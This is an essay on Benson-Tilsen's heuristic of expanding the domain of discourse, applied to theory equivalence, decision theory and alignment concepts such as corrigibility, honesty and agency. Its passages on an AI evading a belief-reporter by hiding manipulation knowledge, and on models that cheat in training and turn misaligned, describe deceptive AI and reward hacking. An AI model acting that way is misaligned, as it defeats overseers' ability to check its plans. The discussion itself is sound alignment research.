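The Galilean's advantage has a limit, however, because physicists had to give up part of Galileo's theory as well. By Galileo's rules, an observer moving towards a light source should measure a higher speed of light than an observer at rest. Einstein's 1905 theory, which reconciled the laws of motion with electromagnetism, gives both observers the same speed.

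Arana Segura's *Equivalence and Theory Expansion* asks when two theories make the same claims about the world. Philosophers usually compare either the form of theories or their content. Comparing form alone can't distinguish "All lions have stripes" from "All tigers have stripes". Comparing content, understood as the set of possible situations in which a theory is true, can't distinguish arithmetic from set theory if both are true in every possible situation. Defenders of both approaches tend to handle such cases by comparing the theories within a larger language. Arana Segura bases the account on this practice, comparing theories by their *expansion potential*, the ways of embedding them in broader theories that respect how people use their terms.

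For example, we can extend arithmetic and set theory to talk about stars. With arithmetic and a way of counting, we can state that there are twelve stars, or finitely many. With set theory, extended to allow sets of physical objects, we can also state that there are infinitely many and specify which size of infinity. We can't do that in arithmetic without borrowing from set theory, so the two theories are not equivalent.

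The requirement to respect use explains why some larger languages don't count. Someone could combine the vocabularies for lions and tigers and add, as a definition, that a thing is a tiger exactly when it is a lion. The two sentences about stripes would then imply each other. But people already use the words for different animals, so the definition is a false claim about animals. By contrast, if one physicist writes Maxwell's equations with ρ for charge density and another uses μ, they use the two symbols in the same way, so their theories are equivalent.

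Benson-Tilsen and Arana Segura both hold that two theories can agree throughout a narrow range and still not be equivalent. But Benson-Tilsen compares theories as "mental objects", so he cares how difficult a person would find the extension. Arana Segura considers what theories can represent and leaves aside how people come to know or believe them. If the inner mover and the natural place are only new names for Galileo's ideas, as in the case of ρ and μ, the patched theory is equivalent to Galileo's, even if it is awkward to think with. If a natural place still has to be a fixed location, as it was for Aristotle, the patched theory cannot accommodate the electron, and the two theories differ on either account.

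Arana Segura's definition of expansion requires the larger theory to keep every sentence of the smaller one. The history of electromagnetism doesn't fit this definition, because Einstein's theory drops Galileo's rule for adding speeds. Benson-Tilsen writes of adapting ideas, which can include giving some of them up, but he offers no way to measure how well a theory adapts.

### Dropping assumptions and keeping meanings

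Some assumptions are hard to drop. Benson-Tilsen asks how one would drop the assumption that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", and answers, "Possible but weird." An example that Arana Segura uses for another purpose helps explain the difficulty. A community uses the sign † according to two rules. Anyone who accepts A†B must accept both A and B, and anyone who accepts both A and B must accept A†B. The equivalence of A†B and B†A follows from these two rules, so the community can drop it only by changing one of them.

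We could do that in more than one way. We could require A to happen before B, as in "she locked the door and left". Or we could follow the many programming languages in which the computer checks the second condition only if the first is true. In those languages, "x is not 0 and 10/x is greater than 1" is false when x is 0, but the reverse order causes an error. The two changes lead to different domains. We can still reverse "7 is odd and 7 is prime" under the programming rule, but that sentence has no clear meaning under the rule about time.

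Dedekind's rule of keeping the old laws partly explains how statements get their meaning in a new setting, which Benson-Tilsen leaves unexplained. Arana Segura offers another partial explanation: when a community adds a new sentence C to its language, the community's way of using † settles what A†C means, although the meanings of the old sentences don't. This explanation assumes that people know how to go on as before. It also lacks a general test for which expansions respect the old use, and Arana Segura doubts that anyone can provide one.

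Sometimes the old use allows several definitions. In ordinary mathematics, we can define a real number as a sequence of fractions that eventually get as close together as we like, and it makes no difference whether we also require them to do so at a fixed rate. For RCA₀, Simpson chooses the stricter definition, in which every fraction after the nth differs from the nth by less than 1/2ⁿ. This makes real numbers easier to compare, because each fraction has a known accuracy. But in the model that contains only computable sets, the looser definition allows more real numbers. The running totals from the stopped programs satisfy it, so they would count as a real number, and that number would be the limit of the totals. This counterexample to the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem therefore works only with the stricter definition.

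## Using the heuristic on concepts of mind and agency

The two definitions of a real number were both exact before anyone had to choose between them, but people who work on AI alignment often have no exact definition of the words they depend on, such as "goal", "value" or "honest". Such concepts, which people use intuitively and in ordinary language, are called *pretheoretical*. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen sets out a method for improving them. One of its instructions, "Expand the domain of discourse", repeats the opening words of his earlier essay's title.

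### Why he thinks the existing concepts fall short

One of his examples is corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He quotes a description of an ideal corrigible agent, which thinks of itself as incomplete, expects its design to contain errors, and welcomes outside attempts to fix them. He finds the description compelling, but words like "error" and "correct" rely on our sense of what people want, and the agent has to apply them even to its own way of judging errors.

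The best-known formal substitute is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score that the agent tries to maximise. Benson-Tilsen says it captures only part of the description. For instance, an agent with a fixed utility function would welcome news that its map is out of date, since a better map helps it score more, but it would have no similar reason to welcome a change to the scoring.

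He discusses honesty at more length in a fictional dialogue. Ḥaḥam plans to make an AI safe by making it honest and asking what its plans will lead to. To get honest answers, he would train a second system, a reporter, to read the first one's beliefs from its internal workings. Rasha objects that people can check the reporter only on facts they already know how to evaluate, such as where the cheese is in a maze, and the AI may have ideas entirely new to humanity.

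Some of those ideas may be hard to translate. A chess grandmaster who wants to tell a beginner that a move weakens the pawn chain, a line of pawns that protect one another, more or less has to teach the beginner what a pawn chain is. Deleting everything the reporter identifies as knowledge about manipulating humans also pushes the AI towards storing the same knowledge in forms the reporter doesn't recognise.

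Benson-Tilsen suspects that honesty appealed to Ḥaḥam because an honest speaker reports from the same point of view from which it plans, so its honesty would expose its plans too. The reporter lacks this property. Ḥaḥam hoped it would reveal what guides the AI's actions, but set out to build one that gives accurate reports. Although Benson-Tilsen doesn't put it this way, the heuristic describes this mistake well. In a person, the same mind reports beliefs and acts on them, so accurate reports usually reveal what guides the person's actions, self-deception aside. Once the domain includes an AI with a separate reporter, reports can be accurate without revealing what guides the AI's actions. The reporter may correctly answer every question that people can check and still miss a plan.

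Benson-Tilsen thinks it is sometimes right to abandon an unclear concept, and gives the example of trying to make an AI that never feels anger. But he doubts that anyone can do without some concept of wanting. A very useful AI has to choose actions for their consequences, and something has to determine which consequences it aims for. People who avoid the word "want" tend to bring the idea back under another name.

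### Where the instruction comes in the method

His method for analysing a concept X has five steps:

1. Start with a promising idea about alignment, and pick a concept X in it that could sharpen the hope or dispel it.
2. Unpack X. Collect examples, clear anti-examples, near misses on both sides, and cases where it is unclear whether the question even applies. Expand the domain of discourse. Then look for examples that separate the different intuitions behind X from one another, and X from the formal concepts that resemble it.
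3. Bring in the criteria. List the statements that X should make sense of, the definitions that depend on it, and the demands on it that conflict. Ask whether one could do without X.
4. Generate new concepts, for instance by splitting X, by making it more precise, or by describing a long concrete situation over and over until a shorter description comes to mind.
5. Restate the examples and criteria in the new terms, see which neighbouring concepts now have to change, and go round again.

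The question about doing without X answers a worry of Mateusz Bagiński's that analysing a concept may bias a thinker towards keeping it.

The instruction to expand the domain comes between the questions about examples and the search for cases that separate one intuition from another. It is harder to apply here than in the 2022 essay, where Benson-Tilsen already had four conditions for a circle and could test each on a new surface. Someone analyzing "honesty" starts with one word and has to find out from the new cases how many conditions it contains.

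Benson-Tilsen uses the word "net" because it is also hard to analyse these concepts one at a time. Questioning corrigibility raises questions about "flaw", "self" and "trying", each of which raises others, until the inquirer gives up. He therefore wants to analyse all the relevant concepts together, and lists just over a hundred, from "agency" to "subagent". The first pass doesn't have to settle any of them, only to provide examples and distinctions that can be used in analysing the others.

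He calls the method "not sophisticated or tested" and offers it as the first obvious thing to try. He also suspects that changing one concept at a time may not be enough, because the intermediate schemes may be worse than both our present concepts and the ones we need. If so, the method will be hard to judge from partial results, since an attempt that would eventually succeed could look like a failure halfway through.

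### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is an example of what the instruction can achieve. In *causal decision theory*, a person chooses the action whose effects they expect to be best. In *evidential decision theory*, a person chooses the action with the highest expected value given that they take it. The two agree whenever an action is evidence only about things it causes. For example, carrying an umbrella keeps someone dry but gives them no evidence about the weather beyond the forecast.

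Newcomb's problem adds a predictor. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the person to take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Benson-Tilsen gives no figures, but suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The evidential expectations are:

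- Opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. A causal decision theorist reasons that the money is already in place. If the opaque box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

The predictor serves the same purpose here as the glasses of different widths in the comparison with Kuhn that a reader made in a comment on the 2022 essay. In everyday choices, people can easily conflate what an action causes with what it is evidence for, just as they can easily conflate height with volume when all the glasses have the same width.

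Benson-Tilsen speculates that a third theory, *timeless decision theory*, grew from cases like this one. Under this theory, a person chooses as if deciding what every copy or accurate prediction of their reasoning will conclude. He thinks its discovery began when someone noticed that people who take one box do better than people who choose "rationally", and that the arguments against taking one box are weakly founded. He also mentions the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which a person and an exact copy each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each would do better by betraying, whatever the other does, but copies choose alike, and both do better if they cooperate than if they betray.

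More often, he writes, people find such problems weird and move on, patch the old theory, or call the problems impossible or incoherent. Calling them impossible keeps the domain narrow, and it is a weak reply to Newcomb's problem because the predictor doesn't need to be close to perfect. With accuracy q, the evidential expectation is higher for one box whenever q × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. This is true for any accuracy above 50.05%, which a friend who knows the person well might reach.

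The theories recommend different choices in the new case, but the case doesn't show which theory is right. People who take one box point to their winnings. Those who take both reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes still gets $1,000 more by taking both. When Benson-Tilsen describes taking one box as doing "better", he is already using the first group's standard.

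Newcomb's problem also doesn't separate evidential from timeless decision theory, since followers of both take one box. Separating them requires expanding the domain again. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Smoking is then evidence that someone will get cancer, even though smoking itself is harmless.

| Case | Causal | Evidential | Timeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choice, no copies or predictors | same choice | same choice | same choice |
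| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Gene that causes smoking and cancer | smoke | don't smoke | smoke |

The last row gives the usual account, but some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a person who has already noticed the craving learns nothing more about their genes from the choice, and so can smoke.

### What never varies

When thinking about minds, people can believe they have widened the domain when they haven't. Benson-Tilsen tries to imagine being a bat by closing his eyes and picturing a cloud of points around his head, each marking the end of a ray. He says this is probably not what a bat experiences, and that even if it were, he would have assumed that the bat thinks in three-dimensional space. He might not notice the assumption, because his own mind arranges everything he pictures in three dimensions.

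The bat's assumption that space is three-dimensional is probably true, so it does no harm until someone wants to change it. Benson-Tilsen asks how one would reprogram a bat to live in a four-dimensional world. An engineer who saw three-dimensionality only as a fact about space, and not as a feature of the bat's mind, would not know what to look for.

He distinguishes this from ordinary anthropomorphism, such as supposing that an alien gets angry. He means assumptions that are more general and harder to see. We might ask whether an alien likes vanilla or chocolate ice cream, but we don't ask "In what manner does it want?" We have words for differences in taste because people's tastes differ, but the structure of wanting varies much less from person to person, and ordinary life gives us little reason to describe it.

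Imagining alien minds is a limited way to apply the heuristic, because someone who imagines one builds it out of their own mind and may include the very feature that the alien was supposed to lack. A geometer who imagines a cone, by contrast, can check the result against exact definitions.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect to find the missing concepts by recording brain activity. He compares this to watching a computer's memory to discover the hash table, a way of storing items so that a program can find them quickly. The patterns in memory change with the data and often from one run to the next, and someone who had never heard of hash tables wouldn't know what to look for. That person would probably discover them sooner by programming computers to do something demanding, because the work would eventually require one.

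To study minds, Benson-Tilsen recommends trying to think well, observing how one does it, and deliberately changing how one thinks. This is an intervention, like the bucket of water on the sidewalk, and it produces cases that passive introspection doesn't. But he admits that many key features of human minds are mostly fixed. The features hardest to notice are therefore also the hardest to vary, so one may need to supplement introspection by studying different minds.

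### Established theories and shared blind spots

Roman Leventov, an independent researcher in ethics and AI safety, objected in a comment on the 2023 essay that the project was too broad. Many of the listed concepts, such as probability, cause and information, belong to established sciences, and Leventov would take them as given and direct philosophical effort to unsettled subjects such as agency, consciousness and value. Leventov argued that a theory of agency should connect to causal inference and learning theory, and that researchers should test it by building AI agents based on it and placing them in worlds like those of the games Minecraft and The Sims, and later in restricted real settings.

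Leventov concedes that the established theories are probably not final, and that questioning them might be the key to alignment, but considers this too unlikely to be worth much effort.

Newcomb's problem gives some support to both sides. One can use standard concepts of probability and cause to state it and calculate both answers, as Leventov would expect. But timeless decision theory changes what a person's choice is taken to determine, and "determine", "control" and "choice" are all on Benson-Tilsen's list.

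The two also disagree about how much combining existing ideas can achieve. In *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, Leventov argues that no single mathematical framework can capture human values, and recommends focusing on at most five to seven existing theories of cognition and value. In an example with admittedly made-up numbers, one theory covers 90% of what matters, a second raises the total to 95%, and a third raises it to 97%.

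This works only if the theories miss different things. If three theories each miss a tenth of what matters and their omissions are independent, together they miss 0.1%. If they all miss the same tenth, together they still miss 10%, and adding more such theories doesn't help. Neither Leventov nor Benson-Tilsen measures how much the omissions overlap, but they disagree about it. Leventov thinks it very unlikely that all existing theories miss the same thing. Benson-Tilsen expects something close to that, because if every question about values relies on the same pretheoretical idea, the answers will all fail to address whatever aspects of the idea nobody has investigated.

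### Cheap questions and current experiments

Benson-Tilsen is also wary of too much questioning. In the 2023 essay he describes "Wittgenstein's tarpit", in which someone stops asking what a word means and starts insisting that it has no meaning. They reject the ordinary use of every idea offered to justify another, so the discussion can never end.

He gives a related warning in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). He wants newcomers to doubt the field's background assumptions without falling into what he calls the "Outside the Box" Box. "Alignment to what?" is an important question, but people often ask it because it challenges the easiest assumption to doubt, and they use it to avoid hearing what more experienced researchers have learned. In the polygon example, the useful step was to drop one assumption and keep the others, because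 someone who questions everything at once has nothing left to compare.

He is just as critical of researchers who restrict themselves to "nice, empirical, mathematical things". He says they are "stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight", like the man in the joke who looks for his keys where the light is good instead of where he dropped them. He writes that ordinary science is great but too slow to solve alignment.

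A commenter asked what then counts as proper alignment research, and listed some current experiments. In one, researchers trained models in an environment full of opportunities to cheat, and the models became misaligned unless the researchers had framed cheating there as good. Benson-Tilsen replied that it "barely makes sense" to call such work alignment research. He added that some of it seems good and that it helps other people see the risks, which may matter more at present because it could help slow the development of more capable AI.

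He compared the task to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. Most current research is like drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some of the work on the internal workings of models is like learning to grind stone, which could eventually lead to telescopes and, much later, to useful lenses. Most mathematical research on agents is like the work that led to calculus. Rocket builders will need it, but it takes a very long time. He said that solving the problem within about 50 years would take "some secret thing" that he doesn't know either.

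Another commenter also argued for caution. Researchers at Anthropic can demonstrate that a phenomenon exists and observe how current models behave, but, as far as the commenter knew, they have no theory that would justify extreme confidence that a technique will work on future models. In the heuristic's terms, using the technique may go together with good behaviour in today's models but not in later ones.

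Still, the cheating experiment itself expanded the domain. As long as models learned to cheat only where cheating counted as bad, cheating and wider misalignment occurred together. By changing how they described cheating, the researchers produced models that cheated without the wider misalignment. This intervention separated the two without requiring a finished theory of values. Benson-Tilsen's complaint still applies to the wider "misalignment", because nobody has said exactly what it is a property of. He maintains that the field has hardly addressed basic questions such as "what are values".

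### Whether agency has a hidden structure

*We are confused about agency* (2026) criticises the slogan in its title, which is common among researchers who share Benson-Tilsen's concerns. Its author thinks there is about a 65% chance that "confused" is the wrong description. The paper argues that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already provide powerful concepts for agency, and that what is left to understand may be intricate, like biology, but not mysterious. It says researchers should name particular confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

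In the comments, one participant said they had no trouble pointing out agents. Another replied with a list of about twenty candidates, applying the second step of Benson-Tilsen's method on a small scale. The first participant accepted a worm, a dog, Amazon and a robot arm, rejected evolution by natural selection, and was undecided about a thermostat. They called a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised program that predicts data by weighing every computable explanation, "sort of" an agent, because it learns in a very general way but doesn't make long-term plans.

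That answer separates learning from planning, two properties that occur together in people. The participant concluded that agents are "an empirical cluster" with no natural sharp definition, and that discussing the properties of particular systems is more useful. Here, expanding the domain has split the concept of an agent into parts without revealing an order among them. Benson-Tilsen would expect more work to reveal one, but we can't tell from the list alone whether it exists.

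The commenters disagreed in a similar way about agents with limited time and memory. The post's author thinks that expected utility maximisation works well as a theory of ideal agents, but doubts that any elegant theory covers limited ones. A commenter replied that a complete theory of limited agents should turn into the ideal theory as the limits are removed. The author answered that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition gives no reason to think one exists.

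Benson-Tilsen compares the study of agency with biology. After Linnaeus had classified species, a biologist could have felt that the subject finally had the concepts it needed, and couldn't have imagined what Darwin would add. Even a biologist in 1900 knew nothing about the networks through which genes regulate one another. A large and useful literature on agency therefore doesn't show that the main concepts are in place. This is a good reply to the argument from existing knowledge, but it would apply equally well to a subject with no more unifying ideas to discover.

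Benson-Tilsen and the author also disagreed about which cases to compare. Benson-Tilsen wants to know what determines a mind's effects. The author doubted that this has a clean general answer, and asked what determines the course of an embryo or an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen replied that these are poor comparisons because embryos and ecosystems, unlike minds, can't aim themselves, and little brings them back once something has pushed them off course. Including embryos can make the question look hopeless, but excluding them means assuming that aiming is what matters. Unlike the geometers, who had defined a surface before they argued about which surfaces to compare, the two had no agreed definition of a mind.

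The two agree that the concepts needed for alignment are missing. The author would work directly on those concepts, such as what it means to trust an AI system. Benson-Tilsen thinks this won't work without a better understanding of minds in general, because a mind that can modify itself may discard whatever feature the researchers relied on. He has since left alignment research, but continued the analysis in three blog posts in November 2025, starting with the concept of value.
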